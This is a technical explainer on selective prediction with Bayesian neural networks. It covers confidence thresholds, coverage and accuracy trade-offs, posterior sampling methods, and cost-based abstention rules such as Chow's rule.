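# Selective prediction with Bayesian neural networks: confidence thresholds and the trade-off between prediction ratio and accuracy

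## What it means for a Bayesian neural network to abstain

Selective prediction allows a model to leave some inputs unanswered. For each input, the model produces a prediction and a confidence score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the model returns the prediction. Otherwise it abstains, and the case passes to an alternative such as a doctor, a human driver, a slower model or a set of hand-written rules. The user gets fewer answers but usually a lower error rate among them. This is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, as it often does in medical diagnosis.

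How much accuracy a network gains by withholding predictions depends on its confidence score, and using a Bayesian neural network is one way to try to improve that score. An ordinary neural network predicts with a single set of weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. A Bayesian one keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions of many weight settings, so disagreement among them lowers its confidence. It takes experiments to find out whether this score separates right answers from wrong ones better than a score that takes less computation.

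### Why a high softmax output proves little

A classifier assigns each input x to one of K classes. A neural network with weights θ does this by computing one real number per class, the logit z_k, and then applying the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(y = k | x, θ) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class with the largest value is the prediction. That value looks like a measure of confidence, and many systems use it as one.

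The formula does not guarantee that 98% of the predictions with an output of 0.98 are correct. The output depends only on how far apart the logits are under one setting of the weights. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives 0.73, a gap of 5 gives 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The labelled examples constrain this gap near the training data, but far from the data the fitted function extrapolates, and the gap can grow large with no examples to constrain it. *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016) illustrates the two-class case with a point well outside the training range that is assigned to class 1 with probability 1, although many other functions would have fitted the same data and some of them would have put the point in the other class.

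Gal's everyday example is a website that names a dog's breed from a photograph. If someone uploads a photograph of a cat, the softmax must still divide all the probability among dog breeds, and it may well give nearly all of it to one. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, notes that the maximum softmax output is also too high on inputs that are merely ambiguous or hard to classify.

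### Averaging over the weights

The Bayesian remedy is to stop relying on one weight setting. It begins with a prior, p(θ), a probability distribution over the weights that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive; a common choice is a standard normal distribution on each weight. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the training data D:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The term p(D | θ), the likelihood, is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the training labels. Settings that explain the labels well gain probability and the others lose it. The result, p(θ | D), is the posterior. To classify a new input x, the network averages over it:

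p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This is the posterior predictive probability. The first factor under the integral is the softmax output from before, and the second determines how much that weight setting counts.

As a toy example of the integral, suppose that only three weight settings are compatible with the training data, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that for a certain photograph they give "beagle" a softmax output of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.05 respectively. The posterior predictive probability is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.69. Ordinary training picks one setting and in effect places the whole posterior on it. If it picked the most probable of the three, the network would give "beagle" 0.99. With a threshold of 0.9, this network would answer and the Bayesian one would abstain.

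Real networks have too many weights for the integral to be computed exactly, so in practice the posterior is an approximation and the average runs over a limited number of weight samples. Even an exact posterior predictive probability is a correct degree of belief only if the prior and the architecture suit the problem. If every plausible weight setting makes the same mistake, the average makes it too, with high confidence.

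### Two sources of uncertainty

A low posterior predictive probability can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as imprecise measurements or inconsistent labels for the same input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little training data to determine which weights are right. Gal also counts uncertainty about the model's structure as epistemic. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Gal avoids the common labels "reducible" and "irreducible" because a better measuring instrument might reduce aleatoric uncertainty too.

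Two photographs on the dog website can both get an average probability of 0.5 for "beagle" for different reasons. The first is so blurred that it could equally be a beagle or a foxhound, and every weight setting gives "beagle" 0.5. The second shows an animal of a type absent from the training set, and half of the posterior gives "beagle" 0.99 while the other half gives it 0.01. A threshold on the averaged probability treats the two photographs alike. This is harmless if the only aim is to avoid errors, but it matters if the user wants to know whether collecting more data would help.

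### The selective classifier

The formal object is a pair. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write it as a classifier h, which supplies the label, and a score g, which supplies a number, joined by a threshold τ:

(h, g)(x) = h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, and otherwise no answer

For a Bayesian neural network, h(x) is usually the class with the highest posterior predictive probability, and the simplest choice of g(x) is that probability, so higher scores mean more confidence. Some texts, including Rabanser's thesis, use the opposite convention, in which the model answers when g(x) is at most τ, so it helps to check the direction of the inequality before comparing formulas.

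Two quantities describe how such a pair performs on N labelled inputs. Coverage is the fraction that it answers, and selective accuracy is the fraction of those answers that are right:

coverage(τ) = (number of inputs with g(xᵢ) ≥ τ) / N

selective accuracy(τ) = (number of inputs with g(xᵢ) ≥ τ and h(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / (number of inputs with g(xᵢ) ≥ τ)

Selective risk is the error rate on the answered inputs, or one minus selective accuracy. These rates are computed from a sample. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines the quantities they estimate as expectations over the whole distribution of inputs, which nobody observes directly.

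Some applied papers call coverage the retention rate. Medical papers often report the referral rate, the share of cases that go to a clinician, which is one minus coverage. Nezhadettehad, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2025) call coverage the "prediction ratio" in *Uncertainty-Aware Parking Prediction Using Bayesian Neural Networks*, a study that predicts how full street parking in central Melbourne will be in the next 45 minutes. Their network classifies occupancy into five bands, from very low to very high, and they chose thresholds of 20% and 30% as the best compromise between prediction ratio and accuracy.

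How strict those thresholds are depends on the number of classes and the score to which they apply. With five classes, the posterior predictive probabilities add up to one, so they cannot all lie below 20%, and a threshold of 20% would never cause an abstention. It can in this study because the network scores each class by its median probability over 100 weight samples, and the five medians need not add up to one.

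*Bayesian-Symbolic Integration for Uncertainty-Aware Parking Prediction* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports how often the 30% threshold led to abstention. With the full training data, about 40% of test inputs fell below the threshold, a coverage of roughly 0.6. When the researchers cut the training data, which should raise epistemic uncertainty, the share rose to between 46% and 52%. When they added noise to imitate aleatoric uncertainty, it was about 47%. Both changes raised the abstention rate, as expected, and by similar amounts, so an operator could not have told from the rate alone which of the two had happened.

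From here on the term is coverage.

### Ten inputs

In this invented example, a network classifies ten inputs, and the table lists them from its most to its least confident prediction. The last two columns give the coverage and selective accuracy if the network answers only that input and those above it.

| Input | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0.1 | 100% |
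| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0.2 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 0.3 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 0.4 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.88 | wrong | 0.5 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 0.6 | 83% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 0.7 | 86% |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 0.8 | 75% |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 0.9 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.51 | wrong | 1.0 | 70% |

With no abstention, the network gets seven of the ten inputs right. A threshold of τ = 0.7 removes the last three inputs, two of which were errors, and raises accuracy to 86% at coverage 0.7. A stricter threshold can lower accuracy. At τ = 0.8 accuracy falls to 83%, because the only additional input removed, number 7, was answered correctly. The remaining error, number 5, is now one of six answers instead of one of seven. A threshold above 0.88 removes that error too, and at τ = 0.9 the network answers four inputs and gets all of them right.

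Selective accuracy therefore need not rise at every step. The number of wrong answers, however, can never rise as the threshold goes up. It falls from three to one at τ = 0.7, stays at one at τ = 0.8 even though selective accuracy drops, and reaches zero at τ = 0.9. The number of wrong answers matters to a user who wants to limit total errors, while selective accuracy matters to a user deciding how far to trust each answer.

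### Calibration and ranking

People judge a confidence score by its calibration and its ranking, and often confuse the two. Calibration is the agreement between the model's confidence and how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence t it gives, a fraction t of the predictions with that confidence are correct. Ranking is the order in which the score places the inputs. A perfect ranking puts every input the model gets right above every input it gets wrong.

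A well-calibrated model does not necessarily rank its predictions by how likely they are to be correct. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every input and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. Any threshold up to 0.7 accepts every input, at 70% accuracy, and any higher threshold rejects every input. Accepting a random subset of the tied inputs would give a coverage in between, but accuracy would stay around 70%, because a random subset is no easier than the whole.

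*An Efficient Confidence Measure-Based Evaluation Metric for Breast Cancer Screening* (2020) compares an ordinary network scored on randomly chosen subsets of screening images with a Bayesian network that drops the images it is least confident about. The ordinary network's accuracy stayed close to 81% whatever the coverage, while the Bayesian network's accuracy rose as coverage fell. The gain came from using confidence to choose which images to drop, since dropping them at random did not improve accuracy.

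Good ranking does not imply calibration either. The average confidence over the ten inputs in the table is 0.80, but the network's accuracy on them is only 0.70, so it looks overconfident, though ten inputs are far too few to establish this. Squaring every confidence lowers the average to 0.67, much closer to the accuracy, but leaves the inputs in the same order. A threshold of 0.81 on the squared scores selects the same four inputs as a threshold of 0.9 on the original ones, and the last two columns of the table do not change.

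Rabanser and Papernot state that any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the accuracy at each level of coverage unchanged. Temperature scaling, a widely used method that divides all the logits by one constant, is a partial exception because it can reorder some inputs when there are several classes, but the effect is small. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, they found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks, which reorders the inputs, helped more.

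Calibration still matters, because it determines which threshold gives which of the coverage and accuracy pairs allowed by the ranking. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy on the inputs it answers equals their average confidence. Each of those confidences is at least τ, so the accuracy must be at least τ too. Without calibration, the threshold doesn't guarantee this minimum, and somebody has to use labelled data to measure the accuracy at that threshold. In the table, the six inputs that pass τ = 0.8 have an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 83%.

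### Where the idea comes from

Abstention predates deep learning by half a century. The engineer C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. His 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Chow's analysis assumes that the underlying probabilities are fully known, whereas a trained network has only estimates of them.

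Bayesian neural networks have a separate history, which Gal traces to AT&T Bell Laboratories. In 1987, John Denker and colleagues there put a prior over a network's weights and gave zero probability to every weight setting that contradicted the training data. Naftali Tishby, Esther Levin and Sara Solla gave the idea a statistical framework in 1989, and David MacKay and Radford Neal developed it at length in the 1990s.

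In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener studied which combinations of risk and coverage are achievable in what is now called "selective classification", the name they adopted for classification with a reject option. They assumed noise-free labels and a set of candidate classifiers that contains a perfect one. Under those conditions, a strategy never errs if it keeps every candidate that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. This strategy closely resembles Denker's construction, but requires unanimity instead of taking an average. For a finite set of candidates, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that the share of rejected inputs shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. For an infinite set, even one as simple as the linear classifiers, some input distributions force the strategy to reject everything. They also remarked that putting a threshold on a soft confidence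 value, as nearly everyone does in practice, does not produce this optimal rule.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought selective prediction to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They took a trained classifier and looked for a threshold that would keep its error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. The threshold could apply to any score that ranks the inputs by confidence, even one that is not a true probability. They tried the maximum softmax output and a Bayesian score from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through the network many times while randomly switching off some of its units. They treated a large variance in the output for the predicted class as a sign of low confidence.

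## How samples of the weights become a probability, and how many are needed

Monte Carlo dropout is one of several ways to obtain weight samples. The methods differ in what they store and what they cost, but the same calculation follows all of them. Training leaves an approximate posterior, q(θ), which stands in for the exact one. To classify an input x, the software draws S weight samples θ₁, …, θ_S from q, runs the network once with each, and averages the softmax outputs class by class:

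p̂(y = k | x) = (1/S) Σ_s p(y = k | x, θ_s)

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates an integral by averaging over random draws. As S grows, the estimate approaches the posterior predictive probability under q.

### How disagreement lowers confidence

Suppose the dog website draws five weight samples for a photograph. They give "beagle" probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.20 and 0.11. The last two samples give "foxhound" a higher probability than "beagle", at 0.75 and 0.85. The average probability for "beagle" across all five samples is 0.63.

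Each of the five networks gave its top class a fairly high probability, 0.89 on average. Averaging the probabilities class by class leaves a top probability of only 0.63. The confidence of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average confidence of the individual networks, and the two are equal only if the same class has the highest probability in every sample.

Averaging the softmax outputs of the weight samples gives a different probability from averaging their logits and then applying the softmax. Take two classes and two weight samples, one with a logit gap of 6 in favour of "beagle" and the other with a gap of 2 against it. Their softmax outputs for "beagle" are 0.998 and 0.12, which average 0.56. Averaging the gaps first gives a gap of 2 and a softmax output of 0.88, which hides most of the disagreement. A common shortcut, running the network once with every weight set to its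 posterior mean, has a similar effect. This "mean network" needs only one pass but ignores the spread of the posterior.

### Where the samples come from

**Mean-field variational inference** gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others, with a mean m and a standard deviation σ. Training adjusts both to minimise

λ · E_q[average training loss] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the expected loss of a network drawn from q, multiplied by a constant λ that is usually the number of training examples. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much q differs from the prior and keeps σ from shrinking to zero. Drawing a sample takes one random number per weight.

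Storing two numbers per weight doubles the size of the model. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) trained a small transformer to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and its mean-field version had 19.8 million parameters instead of 9.9 million. The independence assumption also ignores any correlation between weights. They instead wrote each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and put the normal distributions on the entries of those matrices, so weights that share a factor vary together. This version had 1.5 million parameters and trained in 8.2 minutes, compared with 23.1 for the mean-field version.

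Variational training long struggled on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, made it practical with IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), an optimizer, which is the routine that updates the weights during training. At each step IVON draws one set of weights from the current q and computes the gradient of the loss there. It uses this gradient to update the means and a running estimate h of how sharply the loss curves along each weight. The standard deviation follows from the curvature:

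σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ))

Here δ is a small constant that represents the prior. A weight gets a small σ if moving it would quickly raise the loss, and a large σ if moving it would barely change the loss. Training a small image classifier with IVON took 0.38 hours and 1.7 GB of memory, the same as with the standard optimizer AdamW. Training a GPT-2 language model with 355 million parameters took 44.7 hours with IVON, about a fifth longer than the 37.5 hours with AdamW.

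Shen and colleagues also compared averaging the predictions from 64 weight samples with using the mean weights alone. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, averaging raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 77.5%, but it reduced the expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 3.5 to 2.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, one network's calibration error fell from 15.2 points to 2.1. But for a small network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it rose from 2.0 points to 6.0. Averaging tends to lower confidence, and this network was already well calibrated with its mean weights, so averaging may have made it underconfident.

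**Monte Carlo dropout** requires no change to training if the network already uses dropout. Each random pattern of switched-off units counts as one weight sample. Normally, the full network runs once after training, with dropout turned off. Gal compared this with Monte Carlo averaging on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. For one network, the error rate fell from 7.95% to an average of 7.71% with 100 passes, and 20 passes were enough for a clear improvement. On ImageNet, Gal saw no improvement with the same kinds of network.

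**The Laplace approximation** also starts from an ordinary trained network. It fits a normal distribution centred on the trained weights θ̂, narrower where the loss curves more sharply. In the diagonal version, which treats the weights as independent, the variance of each weight is 1/(G + λ), where G is the curvature of the loss for that weight and λ is now the precision of the prior (one over the prior variance). The method also requires computing the curvature over the training data and storing one more number per weight. Because the distribution covers only the area around one solution, other solutions that fit the data equally well get no probability unless they lie nearby.

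**SWAG** (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) builds its normal distribution from the values the weights take late in training. It can need a lot of storage because it keeps a series of snapshots of the weights. For the film-review transformer, Toure and Stephens report 208 million stored numbers, 21 times as many as in the plain network.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** does not assume a normal distribution at all. It belongs to the family of Markov chain methods, which move from one weight setting to another and accept or reject each move according to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. As *Extracting Barrier Distributions from Fusion Cross Sections* (2026), a nuclear-physics work, explains, this avoids the intractable term p(D), because it cancels:

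p(θ′ | D) / p(θ | D) = p(D | θ′) p(θ′) / (p(D | θ) p(θ))

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a moving particle and steers it with the gradient of the log posterior, so it can move far in one step and still reach plausible weights. If the chain ran long enough, its samples would follow the exact posterior. In practice, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) write in *Position* that the method is very slow in high dimensions and that many samplers need the whole training set at every step.

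Sommer and Rügamer argue that newer samplers have removed much of this computational burden. Starting from a trained network, sampling now takes about as long as the training did, instead of 10 or 100 times as long. But most applications still use networks with only millions of parameters, and nobody can guarantee that a chain has converged. Prediction has become the more computationally demanding part. With hundreds or thousands of stored weight samples, it can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a plain network, even on ten processor cores.

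A shorter chain needs less computation. In *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, Sommer, Schulte and colleagues (2026) compare each new sample with a reference network on held-out data. They divide the probability that the sample gives to the correct labels by the probability that the reference gives them, multiply these ratios together as samples arrive, and stop when the product reaches 100. If the samples were independent of each other and on average no better than the reference, the product would reach 100 with a probability of at most 1%.

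They tested the rule on a vision transformer for ten ImageNet classes, using 16 chains of 100 samples each. With the trained starting networks as references, each chain stopped after one sample. The geometric mean probability of the correct class was 0.47 with these 16 samples, the same as with all 1,600, compared with 0.40 for the 16 starting networks. On CIFAR-10, the shortened chains did not fully match the long ones.

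### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

Averaging those 16 starting networks is an example of a deep ensemble, which averages the softmax outputs of several copies of a network trained separately from different random starting weights. The prediction formula is the same as the Bayesian one, so the disagreement over the name is about the weights used in it.

Training pushes each ensemble member towards a peak of the posterior, or towards a minimum of the loss if there is no explicit prior. True posterior samples would usually lie around a peak, and peaks that hold more probability would supply more samples. An ensemble counts every member equally and has no spread around them, so adding members does not generally make it converge to the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer therefore call an ensemble a valid approximation of the posterior only in special cases.

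They also describe the ensemble's average as a powerful approximation to the Bayesian average. The members end up in different regions of weight space and often disagree about an unfamiliar input, whereas samples from a single normal distribution all come from one region. Someone who cares about the predictive probability may therefore reasonably call an ensemble approximately Bayesian, though someone who wants a distribution over the weights may disagree. Some experiments avoid choosing between the two approaches by combining them. Shen and colleagues trained five IVON networks and sampled from all five normal distributions, and the chains in the stopping-rule experiment started from the members of an ensemble.

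The ensemble's main drawback is that every member needs its own training run and its own storage. Five members of the film-review transformer took 64.7 minutes to train and had 49.6 million parameters.

### Sampling noise at the threshold

These averages are random, because a second set of weight samples would give slightly different numbers. If the softmax output for the leading class has a standard deviation of s across S samples, the standard error of its average is s/√S. With s = 0.15 and S = 30, the standard error is about 0.027. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

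An error of 0.027 makes no difference for most inputs, but near the threshold it can determine whether the network answers. The table gives the probability that an input lands on the wrong side of τ = 0.90, assuming a spread of 0.15 and normally distributed noise. The normal approximation is rough at five samples.

| Weight samples | Standard error | Exact probability 0.91 | Exact probability 0.95 |
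|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.067 | 44% | 23% |
| 30 | 0.027 | 36% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 2% | practically 0% |

Researchers use sample counts across this range. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses five samples for prediction, the main IVON experiments use 64, and the Melbourne parking study uses 100.

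These chance decisions have a limited effect on selective accuracy. A prediction with an exact probability of 0.91 is about as likely to be right as one with 0.89, so accepting one instead of the other hardly changes accuracy on average. The effect matters more for individual cases, because the same scan could get an answer on Monday and go to a doctor on Tuesday. Reusing one stored set of weight samples makes the decision repeatable, but the set has its own sampling error, which is then repeated each time the same input is processed.

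Small samples also bias the confidence upwards. The prediction is the class with the highest average probability, so noise that raises a class's average also makes that class more likely to be predicted. In the foxhound example, drawing one of the five networks at random would give a confidence of 0.89 on average, compared with 0.63 for all five. A threshold chosen with 100 samples per input will therefore tend to accept more inputs if the deployed system draws only five.

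The number of samples needed also depends on the use. *Beyond Car Sharing* (2026) uses a Bayesian network to decide how much work to admit to a pool of vehicles' computers. Its admission decisions hardly changed between 100 and 1,000 samples. The extremes of a distribution take more samples to estimate than its centre, and the reliability of the paper's 95% prediction intervals took more samples to stabilise. The share of outcomes inside them varied by 14.3 percentage points between sites and repetitions at 25 samples, and by 1.9 points at 1,000.

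### Stopping once the decision is settled

A fixed number of samples is more than needed for inputs far from the threshold and may be too few for inputs close to it. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, let the number vary by input. After t samples, they compute a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the exact probability of each class, and they stop sampling as soon as the bounds are tight enough to answer the question being asked.

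Denoodt and Hess use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the exact values at once with probability at least 1 − α, however often the program checks. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at one sample size fixed in advance, so a program that checked it after every draw would have many chances to stop on a fluke.

They give three stopping rules. For an abstaining classifier, the one that matters most is the threshold rule:

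- answer when the lower bound of some class reaches τ;
- abstain when the upper bounds of all classes are below τ;
- otherwise draw another sample.

With τ = 0.90, the network can answer "beagle" if the bounds on that class's probability are 0.93 and 0.99. If the highest upper bound of any class is 0.82, the network can abstain. If the bounds for "beagle" are 0.86 and 0.95, it needs more samples. With a probability of at least 1 − α, every decision that the rule reaches for an input agrees with the decision that infinitely many samples would give. If τ is above one half, the rule also identifies the class, because two classes cannot both have a probability above one half.

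The class-selection rule stops sampling when the lower bound for the leading class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. The distribution rule stops sampling when the estimate for every class is within a chosen distance ε of its exact value. The guarantees mean only that enough samples have been drawn for the approximate posterior in use, not that the prediction matches the true label.

Denoodt and Hess tested the class-selection rule on 1,000 test images from CIFAR-100. They fitted a diagonal Laplace approximation to a trained network, set α to 0.05, and allowed at most 200 weight samples per image. They compared the rule's choices with predictions from a separate set of 1,000 weight samples. The adaptive rule chose the same class on 99.8% of the images, using an average of 48.6 samples per image. Matching this agreement with a fixed number of samples required 136 per image. The adaptive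 method took 0.253 seconds per image, including the time to compute the bounds, and the fixed method took 0.566 seconds.

The rule reached a decision on 89.9% of the images, and all of those decisions agreed with the reference. The other 10.1% reached the limit of 200 samples without a decision and used about two-fifths of all the samples. Half of the images needed no more than 24 samples. A user who accepts slightly less agreement could instead use a fixed 30 samples, which gave 98.4% agreement in 0.125 seconds.

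Denoodt and Hess did not test the threshold rule, and the figure of 48.6 does not apply to it, because different inputs are difficult for the two rules. Their simulation included inputs with exact class probabilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10. The class-selection rule needs many samples to tell the first two classes apart, but the threshold rule with τ = 0.90 could abstain early because both probabilities are far below 0.90. The difficult inputs for the threshold rule are those with probabilities near 0.90, and their number depends on the user's choice of τ. An input exactly at τ might never be settled, so any real system needs a limit on the number of samples and a default decision, which for a cautious user would be to abstain.

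### One pass instead of many

Another approach removes the repeated passes. Variance propagation sends a mean and a variance through the network in place of each single number. If a weight has mean 2 and variance 0.25, and its input is exactly 3, the product has mean 6 and variance 0.25 × 3² = 2.25. The next layer receives both numbers. For a whole linear layer with weights W, input x and bias b, all independent, the rules are:

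mean of output = μ_W μ_x + μ_b

variance of output = (Σ_W + μ_W²) Σ_x + Σ_W μ_x² + Σ_b

Here μ stands for a mean and Σ for a variance. The nonlinear layers are harder. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean network passes on 0, but the average output over many samples would be about 0.40, because only the positive inputs contribute. An earlier method by Li and colleagues approximates such layers by straight lines, so it also passes on 0 and differs from the mean network only in the variance that reaches the output.

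Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) present Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP) in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*. CVP uses the more accurate average for these layers and adds a new rule for normalisation layers, which rescale activations by their spread. The rule includes the activations' uncertainty in that spread. Errors still build up from layer to layer, partly because CVP ignores correlations, so it corrects the variance at key layers with a scaling factor fitted on held-out data. Finally, it samples only the logits and averages the softmax outputs, which takes almost no compute.

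They compared it with sampling on six benchmarks, using networks trained with IVON. The table shows the AURC (the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels) in per cent, where lower is better. The last three benchmarks combine images with text. In VQAv2, the network answers questions about pictures, and in NLVR2, it judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs.

| Benchmark and network | Mean weights | 2 samples | 4 samples | CVP |
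|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6.26 | 6.69 | 6.49 | 6.18 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Base | 2.42 | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.16 |
| CIFAR-10, small ViT | 5.84 | 6.70 | 6.14 | 5.52 |
| VQAv2, BEiT-3 | 7.67 | 7.94 | 7.76 | 7.57 |
| NLVR2, BEiT-3 | 5.61 | 5.78 | 5.55 | 5.24 |
| VQAv2, ViLT | 10.53 | 11.43 | 10.87 | 10.30 |

Two samples did worse than the mean weights on all six benchmarks, and four samples did worse on four of them. A single draw from the posterior is usually a slightly worse network than the one with the mean weights, and an average of two or four draws is noisy enough to rank inputs by confidence in the wrong order. On ImageNet, accuracy without abstention also fell, from 77.2% with the mean weights to 76.4% with two samples and 76.9% with four. Shen and colleagues improved on the mean weights with 64 samples for the same kind of network, so sampling can help for such networks,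 but it takes many times more computation.

The AURC gives weight to every level of coverage, including levels where the network answers nearly everything. The samples compare better under a strict error limit. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the network could answer 25.9% of inputs with a selective risk of at most 1% when it used the mean weights. Four samples raised this to 27.4%, even though their average AURC was worse, and CVP raised it to 29.2%.

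CVP had the lowest AURC on every benchmark, though on ImageNet its lead over the mean weights was only 0.08 points. The scaling factors account for much of its advantage. When Wieczorek and colleagues replaced them with a single factor at the output, the average AURC rose from 6.20 to 6.48, slightly worse than the mean weights' 6.39. A pass with CVP takes two to three times as long as an ordinary pass and uses roughly twice the memory. Wieczorek and colleagues tested CVP only on posteriors from IVON, and other approximations such as Laplace would need further engineering.

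## The best abstention rule when the cost of an error is known

Each of these methods produces a probability for each class, but the user must choose how high the top probability has to be for the network to answer. If the user can assign a numerical loss to a wrong answer and to an abstention, they can calculate this threshold with simple arithmetic.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs C_e, and an abstention costs C_r. For a given input, the most probable class has probability p. Giving that class as the answer has an expected cost of

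(1 − p) × C_e

Any other class is less likely to be right, so it would cost more on average. Abstaining costs C_r for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice, or at least as good, when

(1 − p) × C_e ≤ C_r, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − C_r/C_e

This is Chow's rule, with threshold τ = 1 − C_r/C_e. The decision on one input does not change the cost of any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost for each input also minimizes the expected total cost.

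If a wrong answer costs 20 and a review by a doctor costs 1, the confidence threshold is τ = 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. An answer with a 0.99 probability of being correct costs 0.2 on average, which is less than a review. At a probability of 0.80, the average cost rises to 4, so a review is cheaper. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 20,000 and 1,000 would give the same threshold.

With these prices, answering all ten inputs in the earlier table costs 60, because three answers are wrong, and reviewing all ten costs 10. A threshold of 0.95 gives three right answers and seven reviews, for a total of 7. A threshold of 0.9 would have cost 6, because input 4, with a confidence of 0.92, happened to be right. But if 0.92 is the true probability that such an answer is right, answering costs 1.6 on average, compared with 1 for a review.

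If reviews are too expensive, the network should never abstain. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, put the limit on the cost of a review at half the cost of an error, which is the average cost of guessing randomly between two classes. With K classes, the largest probability is always at least 1/K, so the limit rises to 1 − 1/K of the cost of an error.

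### The Bayesian version

In Chow's rule, p is the true probability of the class, which nobody knows. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, set out the Bayesian version, which puts the posterior predictive probability in its place. If the weights θ were the correct ones, the answer ŷ would be wrong with probability 1 − p(ŷ | x, θ). The user does not know θ and averages over the posterior:

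expected cost of answering = C_e × ∫ (1 − p(ŷ | x, θ)) p(θ | D) dθ = C_e × (1 − p(ŷ | x, D))

The network should therefore answer when

max_k p(y = k | x, D) ≥ 1 − C_r/C_e

The rule determines both the score and the threshold. The score is the largest posterior predictive probability, and under the rule's assumptions no other score gives a lower expected cost. Disagreement among the weight samples affects the decision only by changing their average prediction, so the blurred photograph and the unfamiliar animal from the dog website get the same decision. Franc and Paplham call one minus the largest probability the total uncertainty, because it includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They also derive a rule, for a different purpose, that abstains on epistemic uncertainty alone.

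The same reasoning works for other loss functions. If a network predicts a number and the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the mean of the predictive distribution, and its expected loss is the variance. The network then answers when the variance is at most C_r.

The rule, as Franc and Paplham set it out, has the lowest average cost over hypothetical problems in which the true weights are drawn from the prior and the data are generated from those weights. For a single real problem, this means assuming that some setting of the weights gives the true class probabilities, the prior is reasonable, and the posterior is exact. The version that uses the largest class probability also assumes that all errors cost the same.

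### When some errors cost more than others

A missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. The general rule, which *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) gives for any table of costs, is to compute the expected cost of every possible decision and take the lowest:

expected cost of decision d = Σ_k p(y = k | x, D) × C(k, d)

Here C(k, d) is the cost of decision d when the true class is k, and abstaining is simply one more decision.

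Suppose a missed cancer costs 100, a false alarm 4 and a review 1. If q is the predictive probability of cancer, answering "healthy" costs 100q on average, and answering "cancer" costs 4(1 − q).

| Probability of cancer | Answer "healthy" | Answer "cancer" | Review | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 3.98 | 1 | "healthy" |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3.8 | 1 | review |
| 0.50 | 50 | 2 | 1 | review |
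| 0.80 | 80 | 0.8 | 1 | "cancer" |

The largest class probability no longer determines by itself whether the network answers. The scan in the second row goes to a doctor even though "healthy" has a probability of 0.95, while the network answers "cancer" in the last row with a probability of only 0.80. If review were not an option, the best answer in the second row would be "cancer", despite the high probability of "healthy".

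With two classes, there are now two thresholds on q. The network answers "healthy" when q is at most C_r/C_miss, here 0.01, and "cancer" when q is at least 1 − C_r/C_alarm, here 0.75. It abstains in between. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives these thresholds and the condition for abstention to be worthwhile at all:

C_r < (C_miss × C_alarm) / (C_miss + C_alarm)

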